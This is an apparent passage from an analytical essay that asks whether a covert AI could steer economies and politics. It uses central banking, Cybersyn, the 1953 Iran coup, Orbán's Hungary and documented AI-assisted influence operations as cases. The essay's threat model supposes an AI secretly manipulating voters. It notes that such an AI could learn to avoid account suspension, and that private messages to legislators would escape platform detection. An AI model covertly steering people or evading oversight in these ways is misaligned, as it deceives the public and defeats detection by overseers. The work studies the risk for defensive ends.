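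In the 1960s, economic advisers to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson believed that they could hold unemployment near 4% through frequent small adjustments to taxes, spending and interest rates, which they called fine-tuning. Inflation rose from under 2% in the early 1960s to over 12% in 1974. Oil prices explain part of the rise, but the economist Athanasios Orphanides (2003) found another cause in the figures that policymakers had at the time. Those figures made the economy look much further below its capacity than later revisions did, so the Fed kept stimulating an economy that had little spare capacity.

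From 1979 the Fed, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, tried to control the growth of the money supply, as Friedman had recommended because of the delays in policy. Interest rates rose to almost 20%. Inflation fell from nearly 15% in early 1980 to under 3% in 1983, while unemployment reached 10.8%. But the link between the money supply and spending proved unreliable, and the Fed largely gave up this method in 1982.

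In 1993 the economist John Taylor showed that a simple feedback rule matched what the Fed had been doing since 1987:

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation over the past year and y is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. With inflation at 2% and normal output, the rule gives a rate of 4%. If inflation rises to 4%, the rate rises to 7%. The rate has to rise by more than inflation does, because otherwise borrowing would become cheaper in real terms and push inflation up further. The rule needs no forecast, but it does need an estimate of normal output, which the Fed misjudged in the 1970s.

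Central banks never bound themselves to Taylor's rule, but they became more predictable, and from the mid-1980s to 2007 the US economy was unusually stable. This period is the best-known success of economic feedback. James Stock and Mark Watson (2002) attributed only 20–30% of the improvement in stability to better policy, and most of the rest to good luck in the form of smaller economic shocks.

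The inflation of 2021 to 2023 was a large shock that tested the system. In December 2020 the median Fed official expected inflation of 1.8% in 2021, but actual inflation was more than 5%. Officials thought the rise would pass as shortages eased, and they kept the interest rate near zero until March 2022. By then inflation on the Fed's preferred measure was over 6%. With inflation that high and output at its normal level, Taylor's rule gives a rate of about 10%. The Fed raised its rate to over 5% by July 2023. Consumer price inflation fell from a peak of 9.1% in June 2022 to 3.4% by the end of 2023, and unemployment stayed below 4%.

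The forecast failed and correction by feedback seemed to work, but inflation peaked only three months after the first increase in the interest rate, much sooner than the usual delay allows. Borrowing costs had started to rise a few months earlier, when the Fed announced its intentions, but even counting from then, the peak came too soon. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard (2023) traced most of the initial surge to energy prices, food prices and shortages, which later eased, so some of the inflation would have faded without any action. The Fed also never came close to a 10% rate, so following the rule exactly might have caused a needless recession.

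Central banks have an advantage over a covert AI because they can tell the public what they intend to do. Firms and unions that believe in a 2% inflation target set prices and wages to match it, which helps the bank keep inflation near the target. In July 2012, during the euro crisis, the president of the European Central Bank, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The bank then announced a programme to buy the bonds of countries in trouble. It never bought any bonds under the programme, but Spain's borrowing costs fell from over 7% to about 5% by the end of the year.

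Central banks also have few organised opponents, because hardly anyone campaigns for high inflation. Their opponents are usually governments that want cheap borrowing before an election. White House recordings show President Nixon pressing Fed chairman Arthur Burns to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election.

### Cybersyn, as planned and as built

Salvador Allende, Chile's socialist president, nationalised industry faster than his government could learn to manage it. By the end of 1971, the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. Fernando Flores, a young official in the state development agency, asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer for help. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes how Beer and a Chilean team modelled the factories and created a network that carried economic data quickly between the factories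 and the government.

The alert system was supposed to work like this:

1. Every day, each firm sends about five important figures by telex, a network of machines that exchange typed messages. One figure is the share of workers who are absent, as a measure of "social unease".
2. A computer compares the figures with their normal range and discards those within it. For the rest, it uses past data to judge whether a change is a passing anomaly, a sudden step or the start of a trend.
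3. If something is wrong, the firm's manager gets an alert and a fixed time to solve the problem.
4. If the manager doesn't solve it in time, the alert goes to the committee for that industry, and then to more senior officials.

This design makes good use of officials' limited attention by directing it to the deviations that don't fade by themselves. In practice, the team had access to only one mainframe computer at a time. Medina reports that delays on the first one exceeded 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy machine. The engineer who ran the computing recalled that his office sent its results to the development agency without first alerting the managers.

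| Part | Plan | What existed by the coup |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Connect every nationalised firm | The only part in regular use |
| Alert software | 30 firms by August 1972, over 100 by May 1973 | Produced results from March 1972, but the government did not use it regularly |
| Economic simulator | Test policies before adopting them | Experimental |
| Operations room | Let officials, and eventually workers, make decisions in front of screens of data | A prototype, finished in December 1972, that never became operational |
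| Meters in homes | Let a sample of citizens signal pleasure or displeasure at televised speeches | A proposal |

Cybersyn's greatest success came in October 1972, when a strike by truck owners threatened to bring down the government. Flores set up an emergency centre that handled about 2,000 telex messages a day. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, officials learned from the messages which roads were open and where fuel and materials were most urgently needed. A senior official credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking drivers. The government survived, though the settlement brought three senior military officers into Allende's cabinet.

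During the strike, people used the network to exchange messages quickly. The simulator was still experimental and the operations room was unfinished. The claim that the network made a large difference comes mainly from people who worked on it or in the government, and nobody can know whether Allende would have survived the strike using only telephones.

After the strike, officials compiled a daily report for the president from data that were several days old. Economic statistics had previously taken six months. If uncorrected deviations grow by a factor of 1.3 a month and the government can act at once, the delay formula puts the smallest typical deviation at 7.5 times the typical shock when information is six months late, and at about the size of the shock when information is current.

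But the government fell for reasons other than factory output. Medina reports that Flores came to believe Cybersyn could not address runaway inflation, the lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices, hoarding or the threat of violence. Some of these problems were easy to observe, but the government had little power to change them. The United States was meanwhile cutting Chile's access to credit and funding the opposition. Cybersyn's factory telexes also did not measure the generals' loyalty. On 8 September 1973 Allende asked for the operations room to move into the presidential palace, and the armed forces overthrew him three days later.

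### Iran, August 1953

In 1953 the CIA and British intelligence wanted to replace Iran's prime minister, Mohammed Mossadeq, with General Fazlollah Zahedi. Mossadeq had nationalised the British-owned oil company. The first attempt followed a plan fixed in advance. The Shah signed decrees that dismissed Mossadeq and appointed Zahedi, and just before midnight on 15 August a colonel set out with two trucks of soldiers to deliver the decrees and arrest Mossadeq. Troops loyal to Mossadeq arrested the colonel instead. At 5.45 the next morning the radio announced that the coup had failed, and the Shah fled abroad. *Zendebad Shah* (Koch, 1998), an internal CIA history that the agency released in 2017 with many passages removed, gives these details.

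The plan probably failed because an opponent reacted in time, rather than through bad luck. *The First Try, Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran*, an earlier internal CIA history, says it is fairly certain that Mossadeq's chief of staff had already sent troops to the likely targets before midnight. According to the same history, the colonel is supposed to have blamed two truckloads of soldiers that arrived two minutes late, an explanation that resembles chaos theory because a tiny delay changes the outcome.

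On 17 August, CIA analysts, who did not know that their colleagues intended to try again, wrote that the failed coup attempt had broken the opposition's will. They expected Mossadeq to stay in power, but he fell two days later.

Kermit Roosevelt, who led the operation in Tehran, changed tactics. He had the Shah's decrees publicised so that Mossadeq would look like the rebel, and aimed to win over the army by first winning support in the streets. He also removed the slowest part of his feedback loop by sending few cables to Washington, which was ready to abandon the project. He later joked that he had deliberately kept his superiors uninformed.

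On the morning of 19 August, weightlifters, wrestlers and acrobats appeared at the head of a crowd chanting support for the Shah. Koch thinks local agents almost certainly arranged this. By ten o'clock the crowd was heading for Mossadeq's house. The army had a tradition of waiting to see who controlled the streets, and by 11.30 it had apparently decided Mossadeq was finished. That day the CIA station in Iran cabled that the overthrow was "on verge of success" and asked for five million dollars to help the new government pay its staff (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Station in Iran to the Central Intelligence Agency*, 1953).

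*The Collapse Narrative* (2019) finds that scholars broadly agree on how the coup took place, but they disagree about why it succeeded. Amos Perlmutter considered the CIA's role "not very significant" and attributed Mossadeq's fall to divisions among Iranian parties. Darioush Bayandor (2010) gave much of the credit to senior clerics. Mark Gasiorowski, however, considers the American and British role decisive.

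Koch takes a position between them. He writes that the crowds "swelled spontaneously" to a size that surprised even Roosevelt, and that the CIA could barely influence events in Tehran and could not influence them in other cities. But he thinks nobody would have moved against Mossadeq if Roosevelt hadn't encouraged the main Iranian figures when they wanted to give up. As a CIA historian, Koch has some reason to stress both the Shah's popularity and the agency's skill.

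Both views fit Kuran's model of revolutions, in which a small push can start a chain reaction, but only if enough people are already close to joining. On that reading, Roosevelt's skill lay partly in recognising that enough people were close to joining after the failed coup. The surviving record can't confirm this, because the pages on 16 to 18 August, when he was observing and adjusting, are mostly blank. The CIA also destroyed most of its operational files on the coup in 1962 to free up storage space.

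Iran then had a pro-Western government for about 26 years, until a revolution replaced it with a hostile one. Some historians blame the coup for the revolution, but Koch disputes this. Roosevelt had warned in 1953 against drawing the wrong lesson: "Now we'll think we can walk on water everywhere." The CIA overthrew Guatemala's president in 1954 and came to believe that it could overthrow governments cheaply and at will. In 1961 it failed disastrously at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba.

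### Hungary's sixteen years

In 2010 Orbán's Fidesz won 53% of the vote and two thirds of the seats, enough to change Hungary's constitution. Almost no person or institution inside the country could still block its decisions. Fidesz wrote a new constitution, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 to 15 members, and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which let it replace many senior judges. It also redrew the constituencies and changed the electoral system. In 2018 owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation.

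The government also tracked public opinion through constant polling and questionnaires mailed to voters. It quickly gave up small policies that proved unpopular, which helped it keep the large ones. In October 2014 it proposed a tax on internet use and dropped the idea within ten days because of mass protests. It banned most Sunday shopping in 2015 and lifted the ban a year later, when opponents were close to forcing a referendum.

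This worked in the next three elections. The new electoral rules gave the largest party a big bonus, and in 2014 Fidesz won two thirds of the seats with 45% of the vote. It kept its two-thirds majority in 2018 and 2022.

In February 2024 Hungary's president resigned because she had pardoned a man who helped to cover up child abuse. Péter Magyar, whom Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) describes as a former Fidesz insider, broke with Orbán during the scandal and took over a small party called Tisza, which won about 30% of the vote in the European election that June.

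Tisza won Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 with 53.18% of the party-list vote to Fidesz's 38.61%, on a record turnout of almost 80%, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026) gives Tisza 141 of the 199 seats and Fidesz 52. Fidesz won 10 of the 106 constituencies, down from 87 in 2022. Orbán conceded the same night, the German broadcaster DW reported in *Hungary election* (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, 2026).

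Orbán's own electoral rules made the defeat worse. Between 2022 and 2026, Fidesz's vote share fell by about 15 points and its seat share by about 42, from 68% to 26%. Rules that turn a small lead into a large majority help whichever party is ahead. A controller that strengthens its own position by making a system respond more sharply to small changes also increases the damage from any deviation it fails to correct.

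The size of the majority matters because Fidesz had filled the courts and many other offices with its own appointees. Keystone-SDA's *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026) explains that a two-thirds majority lets Magyar amend the constitution and replace these officials, and that the Constitutional Court could have blocked his reforms if he had won fewer seats. He passed the 133-seat threshold by eight. If Tisza had won narrowly, much of Orbán's influence would have outlasted his government.

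Poor information probably doesn't explain Orbán's defeat. The final poll by the Hungarian pollster Publicus was off by an average of only 0.73 points per party, according to PolitPro's *Hungary's General Election* (2026). Pollsters close to the government had reported Fidesz leads as late as 2025, but what Orbán's private polls showed is unknown.

More likely, his methods of influencing voters could no longer win over enough of them. The economy had barely grown for three years, and the European Union was withholding billions of euros over the rule of law. Orbán told Reuters that media reports about the wealth of businessmen close to Fidesz had probably contributed to the result. The government tried tax exemptions for mothers, and the US vice president came to campaign for Orbán. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) also suspects more desperate measures. It judges that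 an alleged bomb attack on a gas pipeline was probably a provocation meant to frighten undecided voters, but that remains an allegation.

Orbán held power for sixteen years, and an AI that controlled a country for that long could do irreversible things. So the case is poor evidence that steering always fails. It does count against the idea that a ruler who controls the courts, the media and the electoral rules can control voters indefinitely, at least while elections remain real. Orbán still allowed an opponent to run and accepted the count. A ruler who refused to do either would have faced different risks, such as a revolt that no poll could predict.

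### Failures, secrets and missing comparisons

Iran is a famous case partly because the coup succeeded, so it says little about how often such operations work. In 2016 the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke published a count in *The Washington Post* of 66 covert US attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War. Twenty-six of them, or 39%, brought a US-backed government to power. (Her 2018 book, *Covert Regime Change*, counts 64 attempts and finds the same success rate.) The results depended heavily on the method:

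| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting armed groups | 36 | 5 |
| Sponsoring a coup | 14 | 9 |
| Influencing an election | 16 | 12 |

The success rate for elections is high partly because many of the parties that the United States supported were already ahead in the polls. Dov Levin (2016) tried to correct for this. He identified 117 elections between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) intervened to help one side. After allowing for other influences, such as the state of the economy, he estimated that an intervention raised that side's share of the vote by about three percentage points on average.

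A three-point shift would change the result of many close elections, and it is far more than the 0.13 points that ordinary campaign contact gained in the US field experiments. Great powers have stronger means of influence than campaigners, including foreign aid and threats to withdraw it. But Levin's estimate is less reliable than an experiment, because great powers choose where to intervene and no statistical correction can capture all of their reasons. He found that open interventions worked better than covert ones, so an AI that has to hide would be limited to the less effective kind.

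Secrecy also distorts these counts, because researchers can include only exposed or declassified operations. Exposure may be more likely after a failure, when participants go to prison or blame one another, so the true success rate could be higher than 39%. It could also be lower if agencies abandoned many attempts without leaving a record, or destroyed the files, as the CIA did.

Even complete records wouldn't show what would have happened without the steering. Economists can at least compare many central banks over many years, but Iran in August 1953 is a single case, and nobody can rerun that week without Roosevelt. Nobody can rerun Hungary's 2014 election with independent media and the old electoral rules either, to find out how many seats Orbán gained by changing them.

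## Reports on influence operations that adapted as they ran

People who run covert campaigns on social media can see reactions within minutes and change what they post. Such campaigns therefore resemble feedback steering by an AI more closely than staging a coup or setting an interest rate does. Researchers, prosecutors and technology companies have exposed many of them. Their reports contain good evidence of what the operators did, weaker evidence of what the operators' systems could do, and very little evidence about whether anyone changed their opinion or vote.

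### Russia's Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg, paid employees to pose as Americans online before the 2016 US presidential election. According to a US indictment of February 2018, the IRA tracked how many Americans its posts reached, how many people liked, shared or commented on them, and how its audiences grew. Managers also corrected staff. In September 2016, for example, they told the employee who ran the Facebook group Secured Borders to criticise Hillary Clinton more.

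This was feedback, but it measured people's reactions instead of their opinions. The order to Secured Borders didn't depend on the audience, because the managers were checking the posts against their own instructions.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) found no measurable relationship between exposure to the influence campaign and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The study matched the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans with surveys of the same people in April 2016, October 2016 and shortly after the election. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and Trinity College Dublin's *Voting behaviour and exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns during 2016 US election* (2023) reports that most of the users reached were highly partisan Republicans, who needed little persuading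 to vote for Trump. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts and 106 from national news media.

With a sample of 1,500, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as that of ordinary television advertising. It also didn't cover Facebook, Instagram or the Democratic emails that Russian military intelligence stole and published.

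### What the GoLaxy documents establish

In August 2025 two Vanderbilt University researchers, Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein, revealed internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by a research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Benson and Goldstein (2026) write in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that the firm collects social media data, builds profiles of individual users, and tries to manipulate those users with AI personas that adapt. Such a system could respond to each person far faster than the IRA's managers could.

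Much of the evidence is GoLaxy's own claims, and a company that sells influence has reason to exaggerate. The AI Incident Database carries a New York Times report that separates what the firm advertises from what it claims in private. The table extends that comparison.

| Statement about GoLaxy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It gathers data and analyses public sentiment for Chinese companies and the government | The firm advertises this openly |
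| It has a "Smart Propaganda System" that can aim messages at individual users | Claims in its internal documents |
| It has worked for Chinese intelligence and military bodies | Its own claim, with no public confirmation of direct government control |
| It ran campaigns on Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election | The researchers' reading of the documents, which the firm disputes |
| It changed people's opinions | Nobody outside the firm has published a measurement |

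Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) also reports only that GoLaxy "seems to be" using generative AI for operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The documents are therefore good evidence that a well-connected firm wanted to build a closed-loop system, but poor evidence that the system worked.

### AI that decides when to act

AI developers can observe some operations directly, because the operators use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran over 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude, Anthropic's model, decided whether each fake account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of the operation's content went viral, but the operator preferred long-term contact to sudden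 popularity.

This was closed-loop behaviour, but Claude observed only people's latest posts. Anthropic doesn't report that the service measured whether any of those people changed their minds.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine later operations, which used feedback in very different ways. A Turkish company built a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, with profiles of voters in all 222 constituencies and about 1,000 fake accounts. Customers could choose how many artificial views each politician received, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister. The platform's dashboards showed the likes and views that the fake accounts generated, which don't measure what voters think.

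One man in Bangladesh ran an influence operation that used almost no feedback. His software wrote false news in fixed batches and scheduled the videos up to months ahead. People working for an exiled Iranian opposition group, by contrast, adapted to individuals. They had Claude imitate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts, and they analysed about 52,000 messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people.

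Investigators rate the reach of such operations on the Breakout Scale. Category One means content stayed within one community on one platform, and Category Six is the highest. Anthropic rated seven of the operations between One and Three. It rated a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which broadcast daily on a local radio station, as Category Four. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement.

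The clearest example of automatic feedback in Anthropic's report is an espionage case. A Russian group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuild the malware until it went undetected. This loop works well because each check produces a quick, exact result. The suspension of a social media account is an equally clear signal, so an AI might learn to avoid suspension much sooner than it learned to change votes.

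### Operators who mislead their own superiors

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and took credit for events they hadn't caused. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* says they also asked it to find incidents they could claim as their own. OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation at the same time, and Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* says internal reports appeared to exaggerate the campaigns' success through misleading calculations.

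The political scientist Thomas Rid found the same habit in 2024, when he read leaked files from the contractor behind Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that imitates real news sites. He argued that the contractor exaggerated its results to the Kremlin and cited Western alarm about the campaign as proof of success. Like the Chinese officials who under-reported pollution, the contractor distorted the information its superiors needed. An AI that ran the accounts itself could avoid this problem, which may be a bigger advantage than writing better posts.

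The Latin American operation did have a visible result. Its operators impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into organising activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. After a Polish news report, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating it has given so far.

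This success served the operation's aim of inflaming an old dispute. It is much weaker evidence that the operators could have gotten a particular law passed, and the politician may have needed little encouragement. OpenAI also found that stories planted in established media appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, so the operators' most effective method relied on other people's audiences, which they couldn't fully control.

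### The 2026 US midterms

Russian operators also tried to influence the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traces one attempt by a group that researchers call Storm-1516:

1. On 20 October a new account on X posted two fake videos about a Democratic candidate for the Senate.
2. A network of 15 suspected bots shared the post immediately.
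3. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos.
4. Other accounts then shared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists.
5. One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours.
6. By late on 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones. The other two had deleted their posts.

Views are a poor measure of persuasion, since one person can view a video twice and another can scroll past it in a second.

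Fake accounts were common but attracted little attention. The monitoring company Cyabra studied 274,000 posts about six campaigns, and about one in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). But real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. If the one-in-nine figure also held on X, the average fake post there got about one sixtieth as many views as a real one. Cyabra sells this kind of monitoring, and it would have counted any convincing fakes it missed as real users.

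CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that US intelligence agencies found attempts to meddle by Russia, Iran and others, but that these appeared minimal overall. The Democrats won easily despite Russian attacks on their candidates, though the attacks may still have reduced their margin.

### The warning about AI swarms

Most of these operations needed people to plan the campaign, check the results or change the instructions. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns that AI could soon do most of this work. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

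Schroeder and colleagues instead think the IRA's poor results illustrate how cost and slow repetition limit human operators, and that AI could remove those limits. With enough data, an AI swarm might run millions of small experiments, spread the most successful messages and try again. It could also make many accounts appear to agree independently, which matters because people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to share it. The researchers say these harms depend on how platforms, media and politicians respond.

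Millions of experiments would need an enormous audience. Suppose 1% of people who see a post reply to it, and a swarm tests whether another version would raise that to 1.1%. It would need about 163,000 viewers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The 857,000 views of the Storm-1516 video would be enough for only two such tests. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes only about 2,300 viewers per version, so a swarm would soon discard its worst messages. Additional speed would help it little in choosing between messages with similar reply rates.

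In 2023, before the swarm warning, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made a related argument that fears about AI-generated misinformation were exaggerated. They argued that misinformation was already plentiful, that most people saw little of it, and that those who saw the most often wanted it. In their view, cheaper production would not change this. Their argument is a strong objection to the idea that more posts automatically mean more influence. It is a weaker objection to concerns about agents that enter communities and hold conversations, especially now that chatbots have been more persuasive than human experts in experiments.

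AI may not yet be able to run such a swarm alone. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises Anthropic's tests of its model Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. The model did better than earlier ones but still needed substantial human direction for most steps, and it couldn't manage personas and networks effectively by itself. The version with full safety training refused almost every request. These results may not hold for newer models, or for a model whose operator has removed its safeguards.

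### Removal, exposure and prosecution

Operators have often survived countermeasures by changing how they work. Facebook removed about 470 IRA accounts in 2017. The US indictment followed in 2018, but none of the 13 Russians named has stood trial. By 2020, people connected with the IRA were using employees in Ghana and a fake news outlet that hired real freelance writers. Six years later, the Russian operation in Latin America used the same method, with local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

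In September 2024 US authorities seized 32 internet domains that Doppelgänger used. CNA reports that in early October 2026 the operation was targeting the American, Israeli and French elections with more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots.

Account bans have had similar results. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024 and that also used other companies' AI tools. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Associated Press' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reports that the research company Graphika found an X account that had apparently replaced a removed account from the Chinese network Spamouflage.

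Publicity doesn't necessarily stop an operation either. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the institute disputed the coverage and kept posting.

Removing accounts can still weaken an operation, because a replacement account starts without the old one's followers. Schroeder and colleagues accept that defences can't be perfect, and aim to make manipulation require more resources and be easier to discover. Exposure is less useful against an actor that wants to spread distrust, since news of a hidden campaign can also spread distrust.

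### Romania annuls an election

Romania's Constitutional Court used a much stronger countermeasure on 6 December 2024, when it annulled the presidential election two days before the run-off. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, had come first in the first round on 24 November with 23% of the vote. Intelligence services reported that about 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting him had become very active two weeks before that vote. They also said that one TikTok user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted him, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

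Nobody has established how many votes the TikTok campaign won. Romanian officials blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Romanian journalists later reported that tax investigators had traced part of the campaign to money from the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts shouldn't annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone.

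The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, held in May 2025. George Simion, a nationalist whom Georgescu supported, won 41% in the first round but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. Simion's 41% suggests that much of the discontent behind Georgescu's success was real.

The annulment shows that an election result can sometimes be corrected after election day. But the correction was very disruptive, so an actor that wanted only disruption could have counted it as a success.

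### How long operations last

The table gives approximate times between the start of an operation's known activity and a major countermeasure.

| Operation | Known activity began | Countermeasure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRA on Facebook | By January 2015 | Facebook removed accounts in 2017 | Over 2½ years |
| Iranian articles under seven false names | July 2025 | OpenAI announced a ban in October 2026 | About 15 months |
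| A French agency's network of 70 fake news sites | Mid-2025 | Anthropic's ban, in December 2025 at the earliest | At least 4 months |
| TikTok campaign for Georgescu | Mid-November 2024 | Court annulled the election in December | About 4 weeks |
| Storm-1516 video | 20 October 2026 | X suspended two accounts by the next evening | Over a day |

An influence operation can run for a long time without working. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little visible response. The Storm-1516 video reached far more people before X suspended accounts. A campaign that needs only one day of attention just before a vote may finish before anybody stops it.

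Detecting these operations depends partly on cooperation. Outside tips led Anthropic to at least two of the nine operations it found. One tip came from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group and another from OpenAI. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who describe weakening cooperation between the US government, the states and industry before the midterms.

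These detection times all come from operations that somebody found, so they probably make detection look faster than it is. Suppose half of all operations are careless, with a 20% chance of discovery each month, and half are careful, with a 1% chance. After a year, investigators would have found 93% of the careless ones and 11% of the careful ones. About nine in ten of the operations they reported would be careless, and more than nine in ten of those still hidden would be careful.

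AI companies' reports have a further bias. Anthropic selects its most notable cases to report, sees only operations that use its models, and cannot follow the content once the operators publish it elsewhere. Investigators at Anthropic and OpenAI also work for companies that benefit from appearing vigilant.

An operation that swayed millions of voters would probably leave traces in many places, so it would be surprising to find no record of it at all. One that influenced a few legislators through private messages could leave almost no trace. Platforms look mainly for groups of accounts that behave suspiciously alike, and a single account writing patiently to legislators wouldn't fit that pattern.
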